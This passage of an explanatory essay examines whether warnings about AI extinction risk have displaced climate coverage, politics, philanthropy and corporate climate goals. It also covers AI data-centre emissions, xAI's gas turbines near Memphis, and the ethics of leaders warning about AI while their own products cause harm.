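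MeCCO counts articles that mention "climate change" or "global warming". The climate journalist Chris Mooney (2025) describes the drawbacks of this method in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*. A newspaper that prints fewer articles of every kind will also print fewer about the climate, and reporters may have switched to terms such as "net zero". The 2021 peak was also unusual, because the pandemic had postponed the Glasgow climate conference by a year and both journalists and the new Biden administration gave the conference a lot of attention.

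Measuring climate change's share of coverage, rather than the number of articles, accounts for shrinking newspapers. The media watchdog FAIR searched 248 American online outlets and found "climate change" in 2.4% of items in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026). Use of "climate crisis" also fell, so journalists had not simply switched to the stronger phrase.

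### How much of the fall could AI explain?

AI gets enough press coverage to have displaced some coverage of other dangers. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets for January 2025 to June 2026. About 10% of stories mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change. Only 0.05% mentioned both, compared with the roughly 0.2% (10% of 2%) expected if the two subjects were independent, so AI stories seldom mention climate change.

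A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that AI stories went from nothing in 2021 to 10% of the news, and that they took space from every other subject in proportion. Climate coverage would have fallen from 2.4% to:

2.4% × (1 − 0.10) = 2.16%

That is a drop of 0.24 percentage points, so AI would explain about a fifth of the 1.1-point drop in FAIR's count. AI risk would explain less, because the 10% also includes stories about chips, share prices and students who cheat. The estimate could still be too low. Simon and FAIR searched different sets of outlets, and if editors took the space for AI mainly from science and environment reporters, climate coverage lost more than a proportional share.

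The timing also fits the critics' view poorly. Warnings of extinction from AI became front-page news in the spring of 2023, but climate stories averaged 2.2% of the news in FAIR's count from January 2021 to November 2024, close to the 2021 level. They averaged 1.2% from December 2024, the month after Trump's election. Television fits the critics' view better, since the networks cut climate coverage from 23 hours in 2022 to about 17 in 2023. Coverage fell again in 2024, when, Cooper of Media Matters suggests, politics, the economy and foreign conflicts "may have diverted attention".

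People who track climate coverage mostly blame its decline on things other than AI. In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), MeCCO's director, Max Boykoff, mentions "finite news space", Hilgartner and Bosk's idea, but the competitor he names is the Trump administration's flood of news. He also lists newsroom cuts, tired readers, and journalists' reluctance to link disasters to a politicized science. War news takes up space too. The terms "Iran" and "war" accounted for 10.5% of American coverage in March 2026, about as much as AI. In April, the Middle East had the steepest regional fall in climate coverage, 65% on a year earlier, according to MeCCO (2026). That points to the war more than to AI, though MeCCO follows only six newspapers there.

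Some of the loss of climate coverage came from decisions by owners and managers. Grist reports that CBS, after a merger and a change of editor, and The Washington Post each laid off most of their climate teams. An editor without climate reporters will run fewer climate stories whatever else is in the news.

Climate coverage might also have declined without a competing issue. Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem rises and then gives way to boredom, even if the problem has not changed. Mooney similarly suspects fatigue, partly because governments have so little progress to show. The recovery in the summer of 2026 suggests that a dramatic enough event can interrupt the boredom. It also happened while AI was much in the news, in the same weeks that Gates published his essay on AI's dangers.

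In Britain, many newspapers that still cover climate policy have turned against it. *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the website Carbon Brief counted nearly 100 editorials opposing more climate action, over twice as many as supported it. Competition from AI could explain why a newspaper writes fewer editorials about the climate, but it is unlikely to explain why a newspaper turns against climate policy.

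AI may still have done some harm to climate coverage. In *The most important thing we're not talking about*, the journalist Anya Kamenetz lists AI with war, economic shock and Trump among the crises that pushed the climate into the background. But she means AI's threat to people's livelihoods, so even her account gives little support to the claim that fear of extinction was responsible.

Researchers could test for crowding out better by comparing individual weeks than by comparing yearly totals. They could pick weeks when a warning about AI made news for reasons unrelated to the climate, such as the week of the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, and count the outlets that covered a scientific report on warming published that week. They could then compare that count with the count for similar reports published in quieter weeks. If fewer outlets repeatedly covered the reports that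 coincided with AI warnings, that would be good evidence of crowding out. Newsroom records of reporters moved from the climate to AI would help to show how it happened.

### Did AI take the climate's place in politics?

In September 2026 political leaders appeared to drop climate change in favour of AI safety, as the critics had feared. Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two countries that emit the most greenhouse gas, were due to meet in Washington on 24 September. Harlan reported that they were expected to discuss AI safety, but that climate change was unlikely to be on the agenda. Some people feared that world leaders gathering at the United Nations that week would overlook global warming too.

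But Trump calls climate change a hoax, and there is no reason to think he would have raised it with Xi if nobody had mentioned AI. Biden took a different position on climate and pursued both issues with China. In November 2023 the United States and China issued a joint statement on climate cooperation, and the same week Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI.

Trump also dismissed the warnings about AI, saying on social media that they came from the same people who had recently claimed the world would perish from climate change. If attention moved from one danger to the other, a leader who ignored climate change should have given AI more attention. Trump rejected both warnings because he distrusted the people who gave them. This suggests a different risk for campaigners, that a discredited warning about one danger will make politicians doubt warnings about the other.

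Discussion of one subject can sometimes lead to discussion of the other. Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister chosen to preside over the UN climate conference in November 2026, said that it would discuss AI's growing energy use. But that concerns AI as a source of emissions, which does little for people who fear losing control of it.

Many Democrats in Congress stopped using the phrase "climate change" after Trump took office, Grist reports. Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale's climate opinion research, told Grist that climate change ranked 24th out of 25 issues for voters, although about as many Americans worried about it as before. It had slipped because other issues rose, including, for liberal Democrats, the protection of democracy, the treatment of immigrants and the disruption of government services. In a sense these issues crowded out climate change, and politicians who follow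 the polls will respond to that, but AI was not among the issues Leiserowitz named.

Lobbying is another cause. Skeptical Science's *2026 SkS Weekly Climate Change & Global Warming News Roundup #36* lists a report on Brown University research on state bills that would make polluters pay for climate damage. The researchers found that a small amount of testimony from fossil-fuel lobbyists outweighed broad public support. Those lobbyists would have opposed the bills even if no one had worried about AI.

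### Have donors moved their money?

Giving to AI safety is growing quickly, but climate philanthropy started from a far larger base and also grew in the years after Musk's warnings. The ClimateWorks Foundation, which supports climate work and tracks other donors, estimated that donors worldwide gave $7.5 billion to $12.5 billion to cut emissions in 2021 and $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion in 2023. That period includes the first wave of extinction warnings but not the surge in AI money that began in 2025, so these estimates don't rule out a later shift.

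The sums do limit how large such a shift could be. Longview Philanthropy added $177 million to its total for AI risk in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had come out of climate philanthropy, the loss would be less than 2% of the low estimate for climate giving in 2023. A small climate charity could still be badly hurt if it depended on a donor who switched.

The money given to AI safety also probably would not have gone to the climate otherwise. Some of the new fortunes behind AI safety exist because AI companies became valuable. If an engineer at one of those companies sells her shares and gives $10 million to AI safety, climate causes lose money only if she would otherwise have given them some of it.

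The clearest recent loss of climate funding was in public aid budgets. The American cuts were part of the Trump administration's wider cuts to foreign aid, which also reduced funding for vaccines. To show that AI risk has drawn private money away from climate work, critics would need to find donors who closed or shrank a climate programme to pay for AI safety and would not have done so otherwise.

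## Have tech companies given up climate goals for AI?

Warnings about AI don't seem to have diverted much money from climate work, but the AI industry uses a great deal of power. Google and Microsoft both promised to shrink their carbon footprints by 2030, and both footprints are growing. The power demand comes from building AI, not from warning about its risks. Critics sometimes overlook this difference when they cite the growing footprints as proof that Silicon Valley's obsession with AI has pushed out the climate.

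If two companies open identical data centres, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI, their emissions are the same even if one chief executive gives speeches about human extinction from AI and the other thinks such speeches are silly. A campaigner who gives the same speeches but owns no data centre emits little apart from travel.

### Two promises for 2030

In 2020 Microsoft promised to become carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon from the air than it emitted. Google set a goal of net-zero emissions by the same year. It describes this as halving its emissions from 2019 levels and investing in carbon removal.

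| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for 2030 | Net zero, with emissions at half their 2019 level | Carbon negative |
| Emissions since the base year | Up 81% since 2019 | Up 58% since 2020 |
| Emissions in the latest year reported | Up 18% | Up 25% |

ESG Dive reports that Google's emissions rose 81% between 2019 and 2025. The 18% rise in 2025 was the largest one-year rise Google has ever reported, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). To meet its goal of halving its 2019 emissions by 2030, Google would have to cut emissions by 72% from their 2025 level. The Microsoft figures come from its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) and cover its 2025 financial year.

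Most of the increase in Google's emissions came from its suppliers. Kate Brandt, the company's chief sustainability officer, says in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026) that supply-chain emissions grew by 25% in 2025, partly because the Asian grids that power its suppliers have too little clean energy. Emissions from Google's own operations fell by 2%, even though its electricity demand rose by 37%. Brandt says that Google remains committed to its goals, which she calls "intentionally aspirational", but that reaching them is getting harder because AI data centres are being built faster than grids are getting cleaner.

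The fall in operational emissions depends on how Google counts electricity. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* puts emissions from the energy that Google's parent, Alphabet, bought in 2025 at 15.1 million tonnes based on the average mix of the local grids, or 2.8 million after allowing for Alphabet's contracts for renewable power. Google uses the lower figure when it reports its operational emissions. The contracts can help add renewable power, because a developer with a guaranteed buyer can build a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have financed. But when a data centre runs on gas power at night, the gas plant still emits carbon dioxide, even if Alphabet has a contract with a solar farm.

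Accounting also explains part of Microsoft's 25% jump, a figure that The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* fairly calls both worse and more honest than it looks. The company used to buy certificates from wind and solar farms that would have operated anyway, which lowered its emissions on paper without adding any clean power to the grid. It stopped so that it could spend the money on new projects. Emissions from the energy it buys then rose from nearly 2% of its footprint to 13%, or from about 0.3 million tonnes to 2.6 million, which is more than half of the year's total increase of 4.1 million tonnes. But even if that entire rise were a change on paper, the rest of Microsoft's footprint grew by about 11%.

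Microsoft could in theory emit more and still keep its promise to become carbon negative by 2030, if it paid for enough carbon removal. It expects the 29 removal projects it added in 2025 to remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades. That averages about 1.5 million tonnes a year, compared with the 20.3 million the company emitted in its last financial year. Earlier contracts will help, but Microsoft would need many more, or much lower emissions, to meet its goal.

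Both companies also say that their emissions would have been far higher without their efforts. Google estimates that its 2025 footprint was a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. That comparison sets a low standard, because it assumes a company that builds just as many data centres and does almost nothing to reduce emissions from their power.

Neither company has formally given up its climate goal, but both are building so fast that they are moving further from it. Both attribute this to building data centres and making the hardware inside them. Amazon also reported a double-digit rise in emissions, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*, although its leaders have said much less about extinction than Google DeepMind's have. If warnings about extinction were responsible for the rise in emissions, one would expect Amazon to have done better.

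Fear of AI helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Both companies now need enormous amounts of power because their founders decided to respond to the danger by building AI themselves. People who share the fear but want nobody to build AI are asking for fewer data centres.

### How much electricity does AI use?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of global demand. Data centres also store photographs and process payments, but consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030. In November 2026, the IEA raised its projection slightly, to 1,000 terawatt-hours. AI sites account for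 about three quarters of the growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), which comes to nearly 400 terawatt-hours a year.

The energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query would now take less than 1% of the electricity data centres consume. AI's total energy use is still rising because more people use it, and for more demanding tasks. Generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

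The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. By the IPCC's rule of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, ten years at that level would warm the planet by:

10 × 0.35 billion tonnes × 0.45°C / 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 0.0016°C

So AI can make a company miss its climate target while contributing only a small part of global warming. It matters much more to people who share a data centre's power grid or breathe the air near it.

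### Gas turbines outside Memphis

In parts of the United States a new data centre may wait years for a grid connection, so some developers build their own power stations on site. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in America. An AI data centre's power demand can swing by more than half within a second, so an operator that relies on gas alone has to install 30 to 70% more capacity than it would otherwise need.

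Musk's company xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, did this twice near Memphis, Tennessee. At its first site it ran as many as 35 turbines, which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said had no permits. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put 27 turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that it was using 69 by October 2026.

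Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that these turbines needed no air permits because they stood on trailers, which made them "temporary" and "mobile". In March 2026 it issued a permit for the site, where xAI planned to run 41 turbines, according to the NAACP (2026). The NAACP sued in April over the turbines already running without a permit. The Justice Department asked for the suit to be dismissed, calling the data centre a matter of "paramount national security", but Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request for dismissal and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under the state's rules. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction.

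The lawsuit is about local air pollution. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 180 tons of fine particles a year, though the court has not tested these numbers. The turbines also emit carbon dioxide. The complaint puts their combined capacity at 495 megawatts or more, and small gas turbines release roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If all 27 ran at full power all year, they would emit:

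495 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.5 tonnes ≈ 2.2 million tonnes

That is not far below what Microsoft reports for all the energy it buys worldwide. The true figure for those 27 is probably lower because some will stand idle as spares, but xAI has since added dozens more. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). A permit would answer the NAACP's legal complaint, but a larger gas plant could emit even more carbon dioxide.

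Simon Stiell, who heads the UN's climate agency, criticized such plants in November 2026 at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey. The news agency IANS reported his objection that burning gas away from the grid still puts carbon dioxide into the air. He wanted AI companies to:

- set credible climate targets and bring their investments into line with the Paris Agreement;
- invest in renewable power and use energy more efficiently;
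- disclose how much energy and water they consume;
- give the communities around their data centres a real say;
- make sure that poor countries share the benefits of AI.

Stiell warned that the companies' "licence to operate" was already at risk, and that a change in politics could bring tougher rules. Google and Microsoft could reply that they already publish targets and a good deal of data. His standard of "credible" is harder for them to meet, because a target to halve emissions is less credible when emissions have risen by 81%. His demands all concern how companies build and run AI, so a company could meet them and still warn about extinction from AI.

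### Tesla's change of purpose

Google and Microsoft still list their climate goals. Tesla has rewritten its statement of what the company is for.

In his first "master plan" for Tesla, in 2006, Musk wrote that the company's main purpose was to speed the move from a "mine-and-burn hydrocarbon economy" to a solar electric one. An expensive sports car would pay for a cheaper car, which would pay for one that was cheaper still. The second plan, in 2016, added solar roofs, electric lorries and self-driving cars that could earn money for their owners. The third, in 2023, was almost entirely about energy. It estimated that the world could run on sustainable power with 30 terawatts of renewable generation, 240 terawatt-hours of storage and $10 trillion of investment.

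The fourth plan, in September 2025, focused on bringing AI into the physical world, above all through Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and promised "sustainable abundance". Tesla's annual report for 2024 had still described the company's mission as accelerating the world's transition to sustainable energy. In January 2026, Tesla told investors that its mission was now to build a world of "amazing abundance". It also said that it would stop making two of its electric cars, the Model S and Model X, to make room for robot production, and that it would invest $2 billion in xAI, which gets electricity from gas turbines.

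However, a mission statement is weak evidence of what a company does. An electric car saves the same amount of petrol whether its maker talks about the climate or about abundance. Tesla delivered about 1.64 million cars in 2025, down from 1.79 million in 2024, but it installed a record amount of battery storage, which helps grids use more wind and solar power. The fall in car sales had causes besides AI, including Chinese competition, ageing models and anger at Musk's politics.

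Tesla's change is still good evidence that building AI can displace a climate goal. It is poor evidence that warnings about AI risk have the same effect, because the fourth plan is optimistic about AI throughout. If Musk's fear of AI had shaped the plan, it would probably be more cautious about deploying intelligent robots widely.

### What Musk has given away

Musk's donations also suggest that worry about AI did not replace his interest in the climate. In 2021, six years after his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, he funded a $100 million carbon removal competition run by the XPRIZE Foundation. Finalists had to remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and show how they could eventually remove billions. Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize in April 2025. It spreads crushed basalt on farmland in India, where the rock reacts with carbon dioxide and stores it.

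By this count, he gave ten times as much to carbon removal as to AI safety. He also gave roughly $40 million to OpenAI while it was purely a nonprofit. Even if that counts as a gift to AI safety, which is generous given what OpenAI became, he still gave twice as much to carbon removal.

Musk is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so these sums are weak evidence of his priorities. In 2024 he spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, far more than he gave to either cause. Trump has since signed a law ending the federal tax credit for electric car buyers. Musk opposed that law for other reasons, but his election spending probably affected the climate more than his prize did. The main reasons he gave for that spending did not include fear of AI.

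### Will AI cut more emissions than it adds?

Some people in the climate business think AI's future climate benefits justify the extra emissions. In Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), the investor Andrew Beebe admits that data centres' carbon emissions are a worse problem than their financial cost, and mentions a gas plant of nearly a gigawatt that will power a Google data centre in Texas. But he also points to a 17-week trial on 2,400 transatlantic flights, in which Google used AI to help airlines avoid contrails, the thin clouds that form behind aircraft and trap heat. In an earlier test on 70 flights, pilots who used Google's predictions made 54% fewer contrails.

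The AI researcher Andrew Ng had made a broader case for AI in June 2023. In his letter *Existential Risk?*, he wrote that he struggles to see how AI could cause human extinction and expects its net effect to be "a massive contribution to society". His examples are better healthcare, safer cars, education and cheaper goods, but not lower emissions, so the letter doesn't support the claim that AI will help the climate on balance. At about the same time, though, Ng wrote on Twitter that AI would be a key part of the answer to climate change and pandemics and should therefore go faster.

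Google says that nine of its products helped other people cut an estimated 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, "roughly three times Google's own emissions". That comparison excludes some of Google's supply-chain emissions. With the 18.8 million tonnes in Alphabet's full inventory, the ratio is about 2.2. The 41 million figure also depends on Google's own estimate of what emissions would have been without its products. If a family buys a smart thermostat because it has already decided to use less heating, Google may be counting savings that the family would have made anyway.

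Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) lists the nine products, which include Nest thermostats, fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, tools for planning solar panels, contrail avoidance and Waymo's driverless taxis. Most are specialized systems, and several are older than the chatbot boom. Companies are building the new data centres largely to train and run general systems, so savings from specialized products don't justify the data centres' emissions. That would take evidence that general systems cut emissions too. They may well do so, for instance by helping to discover battery materials, as Gates hopes, but that benefit is still mostly a forecast.

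Independent estimates of how much AI could cut emissions are large. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA calculated that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industries adopted them widely. That is four times what it expects data centres to emit. Nicholas Stern of the London School of Economics and his colleagues estimate a potential cut of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, though part of their estimate depends on AI making meat substitutes good enough to change what people eat.

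These are estimates of what AI could do. The IEA says the energy industry has so far made poor use of it, mainly because of a lack of digital skills. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* also contrasts AI's potential with its current use. Enthusiasts tend to leave out that if AI makes economies grow faster, people will buy and travel more. The IEA estimates this could raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%.

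Energy use now emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so each 1% increase in energy use adds about 0.38 billion tonnes at today's mix of fuels. The rough calculation in the table starts with the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of savings, then subtracts both 0.35 billion tonnes for data centres and the emissions from extra growth.

| Extra energy demand from growth | All of the savings achieved | Half of the savings achieved |
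|---|---|---|
| 1% | Net cut of 0.7 billion tonnes | About zero |
| 4% | Net rise of 0.5 billion tonnes | Net rise of 1.2 billion tonnes |

This probably overstates the emissions from growth, because the IEA expects most of the growth in rich countries and in services, and energy will be cleaner by 2035. But it shows that AI is far from certain to offset its own emissions, even with the IEA's optimistic figure for savings. The IEA also finds that energy policy and energy technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does. A carbon tax makes people more likely to use AI to save fuel and less likely to use it to burn more.

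### Would slower AI ease the pressure on energy?

Whether slowing AI down for safety's sake would save much energy depends on which AI activities it slows, so people who want a slowdown may not be natural allies of people who want fewer data centres.

If governments banned companies from training more powerful models but let them sell existing ones, the ban might save little electricity, because the chips meant for training could answer customers' questions instead and would draw about as much power. Requiring companies to test each model for six months before release would have a similar weakness. Limiting the number of chips or new data centres would reduce electricity use directly.

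The slowdown would also have to cover most of the industry. The IEA reports that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and that advanced chips are scarce. If one company cancels a project, the next company in the queue can take its grid connection and chips. A slowdown in one country could also send data centres to another that gets more of its electricity from coal.

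Building fewer data centres would also mean building less clean power. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and they are helping to finance new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plants. If Google cancels a data centre and the wind farm that would have supplied it, emissions from electricity hardly change. Emissions fall more if a government stops a data centre that would have run on gas, or if somebody else buys the wind power and closes a coal plant.

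Even a slowdown that met all these conditions would do little about global warming. If it delayed the growth of data centres by two years, it would prevent at most about two years of emissions at the 2035 level:

2 × 0.35 billion tonnes × 0.45°C / 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 0.0003°C

That is less than a tenth of the 0.004°C of extra warming that a two-year delay to AI-assisted clean technology might cause, on the invented figures used earlier. Both effects are tiny compared with what people who fear AI think is at stake, so the climate gives them little reason to favour or oppose a slowdown. People in places such as Southaven have a better reason to favour one, because they would breathe cleaner air, and so do households whose electricity bills might otherwise rise to pay for new power lines.

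One advantage of limiting data centres for AI safety is that the largest sites are hard to hide. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres, which had a combined capacity of about 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and uses satellites to follow construction. Governments that agreed to a limit could use the same method to check on one another. But if the energy needed for each task keeps falling tenfold a year, a fixed supply of power will soon run much more capable systems. Governments that wanted to hold back dangerous AI would therefore have to limit computing as well as electricity, and keep lowering the limit as the software improved.

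## Must leaders fix their own products before they warn about AI?

xAI would owe its neighbours in Southaven something for the exhaust from its turbines even if air pollution were a minor problem elsewhere. In the same way, Tesla owes something to the people its cars injure, however many people die of other causes. This is the idea behind the responsibility claim, that leaders should fix their own products before they turn to anything else. It needs a reason why a company should put the harm it causes ahead of greater harm that it doesn't cause.

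### Is causing harm worse than failing to prevent it?

Philosophers distinguish the duty not to harm people from the duty to protect them from harm from other sources, and many think the first is stricter. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Fiona Woollard illustrates this with two versions of a story. A snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In the first version, a boulder blocks his road, and he can move it only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man named Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Woollard thinks Bob may drive on in the second version but may not push the boulder in the first, although both men's lives are at stake in each.

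Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn explained such judgements by arguing that a person's right not to suffer interference is stronger than a right to receive help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts Quinn's argument that if others could kill someone whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't single out rights against interference, because favouring rights that concern the upper half of the body would also give people some say over their bodies, and that would be absurd. Woollard answers that someone who does harm interferes with what belongs to the victim, while a strict duty to prevent harm would put the helper's own body and property at other people's disposal. She concludes that people need both protection from harm and some freedom to refuse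 help.

James Rachels denied that the distinction matters in itself. He imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and Jones, who goes in to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith kills and Jones only lets die, but Rachels thought their behaviour equally bad. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. Police need less of a reason to enter your home than a neighbour does, but a police break-in without any good reason is at least as bad as a neighbour's. That seems a good answer, since neither Smith nor Jones has any justification. If Rachels is right anyway, the responsibility claim loses its special force, and leaders should spend each hour where it does most good.

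### What a carmaker owes

The duty not to harm can't require carmakers to sell cars that never hurt anyone, because then nobody could sell cars. A more reasonable version forbids carmakers from exposing people to risks they have no good reason to accept. If driving software makes every pedestrian safer, each has a reason to accept it beforehand, including anyone it later kills. If it makes passengers safer but pedestrians less safe, the pedestrians can reasonably object even if total deaths fall.

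It can also be unclear whether the software causes a death or only fails to prevent one. Suppose a driver falls asleep and his car hits a cyclist because its emergency brake did not detect her. The driver caused the crash, and the brake only failed to prevent it. If the software steers into the cyclist, the car itself does the harm. But if the maker has advertised that the brake will always stop for cyclists, and the driver looks at his phone because he believes it, the maker has helped to cause the crash even though the brake did nothing. Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to driverless cars depends partly on such background expectations, and that society has not settled many of them. Tesla's responsibility for a crash therefore depends partly on what it tells its drivers.

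Carmakers have already sold most of the cars that will crash next year, so they now have to prevent their past conduct from killing someone. Jason Hanna studied a similar problem, in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Poisoner. A woman has poisoned a teapot from which a man will drink this afternoon, and she can either warn him or save five other people from drowning. Hanna thinks she must warn the man, although she would normally have to save the five.

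The woman poisoned the tea deliberately, whereas a carmaker usually learns of a defect after the sale. But if she had mistaken the poison for sugar, it would still seem wrong to leave the man to drink it, though perhaps less clearly so when five other lives are at stake. Hanna's judgement changes the answer for the carmaker in the earlier discussion of marginal value. That carmaker could order a software fix that would prevent 20 deaths or lobby for a climate treaty and prevent 100 in expectation. Counting lives favours the lobbying, but if her own cars would kill those 20 people, the responsibility claim favours the fix, at least when the other option saves only five times as many lives. Few people would still choose the fix if the other option saved a million.

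The duty to undo one's past harm also doesn't justify every way of fulfilling it. Hanna says the poisoner may not run over an unconscious man on a mountain road, even to warn five people who are about to drink the tea. Likewise, a carmaker shouldn't rush out an untested update that endangers one group of drivers to protect another.

Charlotte Unruh points out that climate change can have the same structure, because people who emitted carbon dioxide in the past must decide whether to limit the warming it causes. By this reasoning, Google and Microsoft have a special duty to deal with their own emissions, but not everyone else's.

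### Does the duty require silence?

A chief executive with a duty to repair a product must make sure the repair gets done, but she seldom does it herself. She can assign engineers to a defect in a car in the morning, check that they have what they need, and give a speech about AI in the afternoon. If she gives the speech but ignores the defect, she is at fault for ignoring the defect, since cancelling the speech would not make the car any safer.

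The responsibility claim is also unworkable if "before" is taken literally. A company that has sold millions of cars will always have some defect to fix, so its leader could never warn about AI. For the same reason, a drugmaker could never warn about a pandemic. The claim makes more sense as a rule about which task should take priority when two tasks conflict.

Fixing a product and warning about AI sometimes conflict. A leader might move the only engineers who understand a fault to AI safety work. He might use a meeting with a senator to change the subject from car crashes to superintelligence. His talk about how fast AI is advancing might also lead customers to trust their cars too much. In each case the responsibility claim gives him a reason to change what he is doing, though only the last two cases are objections to what he says. Showing that Musk gave many speeches about AI while Teslas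 crashed is not enough to establish that any of these things happened.

### Pinker's challenge to Musk

On a Wired podcast in 2018, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker questioned Musk's sincerity, saying that if Musk "was really serious about the AI threat he'd stop building those self-driving cars". He added that the cars were the first kind of advanced AI that people would see. Schilling's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future* quotes a harsher remark from the same interview, that Musk "hypocritically" warned about AI while being "the world's most energetic purveyor of it".

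Musk answered on Twitter that Pinker didn't understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's, and general AI. He wrote that general AI "*literally* has a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". A utility function measures how well an outcome meets a system's goals. Schilling, a professor of management, explains that narrow software can get better at its task but can't replace the objective it was built for.

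Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, sided with Musk and called Pinker's statement "deeply silly", because even a perfect self-driving car would have nothing like a mind that could decide to hurt people. This is a fair criticism of Pinker's remark about stopping production, since someone can fear nuclear war and still run an X-ray clinic. But the technologies are not completely separate, and Morris concedes that work on Autopilot might contribute something to general AI.

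Pinker made a better argument in the same interview, when he observed that Musk didn't worry about his cars deciding to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks, mowing people down". Presumably he meant that engineers build safety into a machine along with its abilities, so if Musk trusted them to do this for cars, he should trust them to do it for more capable systems. But Tesla's engineers have not fully succeeded even with cars, some of which have run red lights or driven the wrong way. Cars are also an easier case, because carmakers can learn from each crash and a faulty car doesn't resist an update. Pinker's comparison therefore gives some support to Musk's fear of AI, though it also reflects badly on his cars.

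Musk's reply has weaknesses too. Nobody had built a general AI in 2018, so nobody could say how much computing power it "literally" had. More importantly, the distinction between narrow and general AI answers Pinker, since narrow software can't take over the world, but it doesn't answer Calo, whose claim about responsibility requires only that such software can kill a driver.

Pinker wasn't persuaded. In an interview that a forum user, C C, reposted in *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*, he said that general AI did not exist and was "probably an incoherent concept", since intelligence makes sense only relative to particular goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. Even if he is right that no machine could be good at every conceivable task, one that did most human jobs better than people can could still be dangerous.

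Musk can no longer use the distinction between narrow and general AI to argue that the danger comes from other people's work, because xAI works on general systems. Pinker's case would be much stronger if he told Musk to stop building them.

### Do the warnings serve the people who give them?

In May 2022 Musk predicted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) replied in the Fortune article *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that exaggerating AI's potential "may serve Tesla by diverting attention from the many problems" with its driving software. They criticized Musk's forecast more than his warnings, though a reader who believes that AGI is near may also find the warnings more convincing.

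Marcus and Wadhwa offered Musk a bet on his AGI forecast. To win, he would need AI to pass at least three of five tests, which included following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Marcus put up $100,000, Wadhwa matched it, and others raised the total to $500,000. Musk did not respond. His silence is weak evidence of what he believed, because the money was trivial to him and he may not have wanted the publicity. The forecast looks less outlandish now than it did then. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, two thirds of the researchers thought that AGI already existed or would within five years, although the survey used a definition that was easier to meet. Even if Musk made the forecast to help Tesla, it could prove roughly right.

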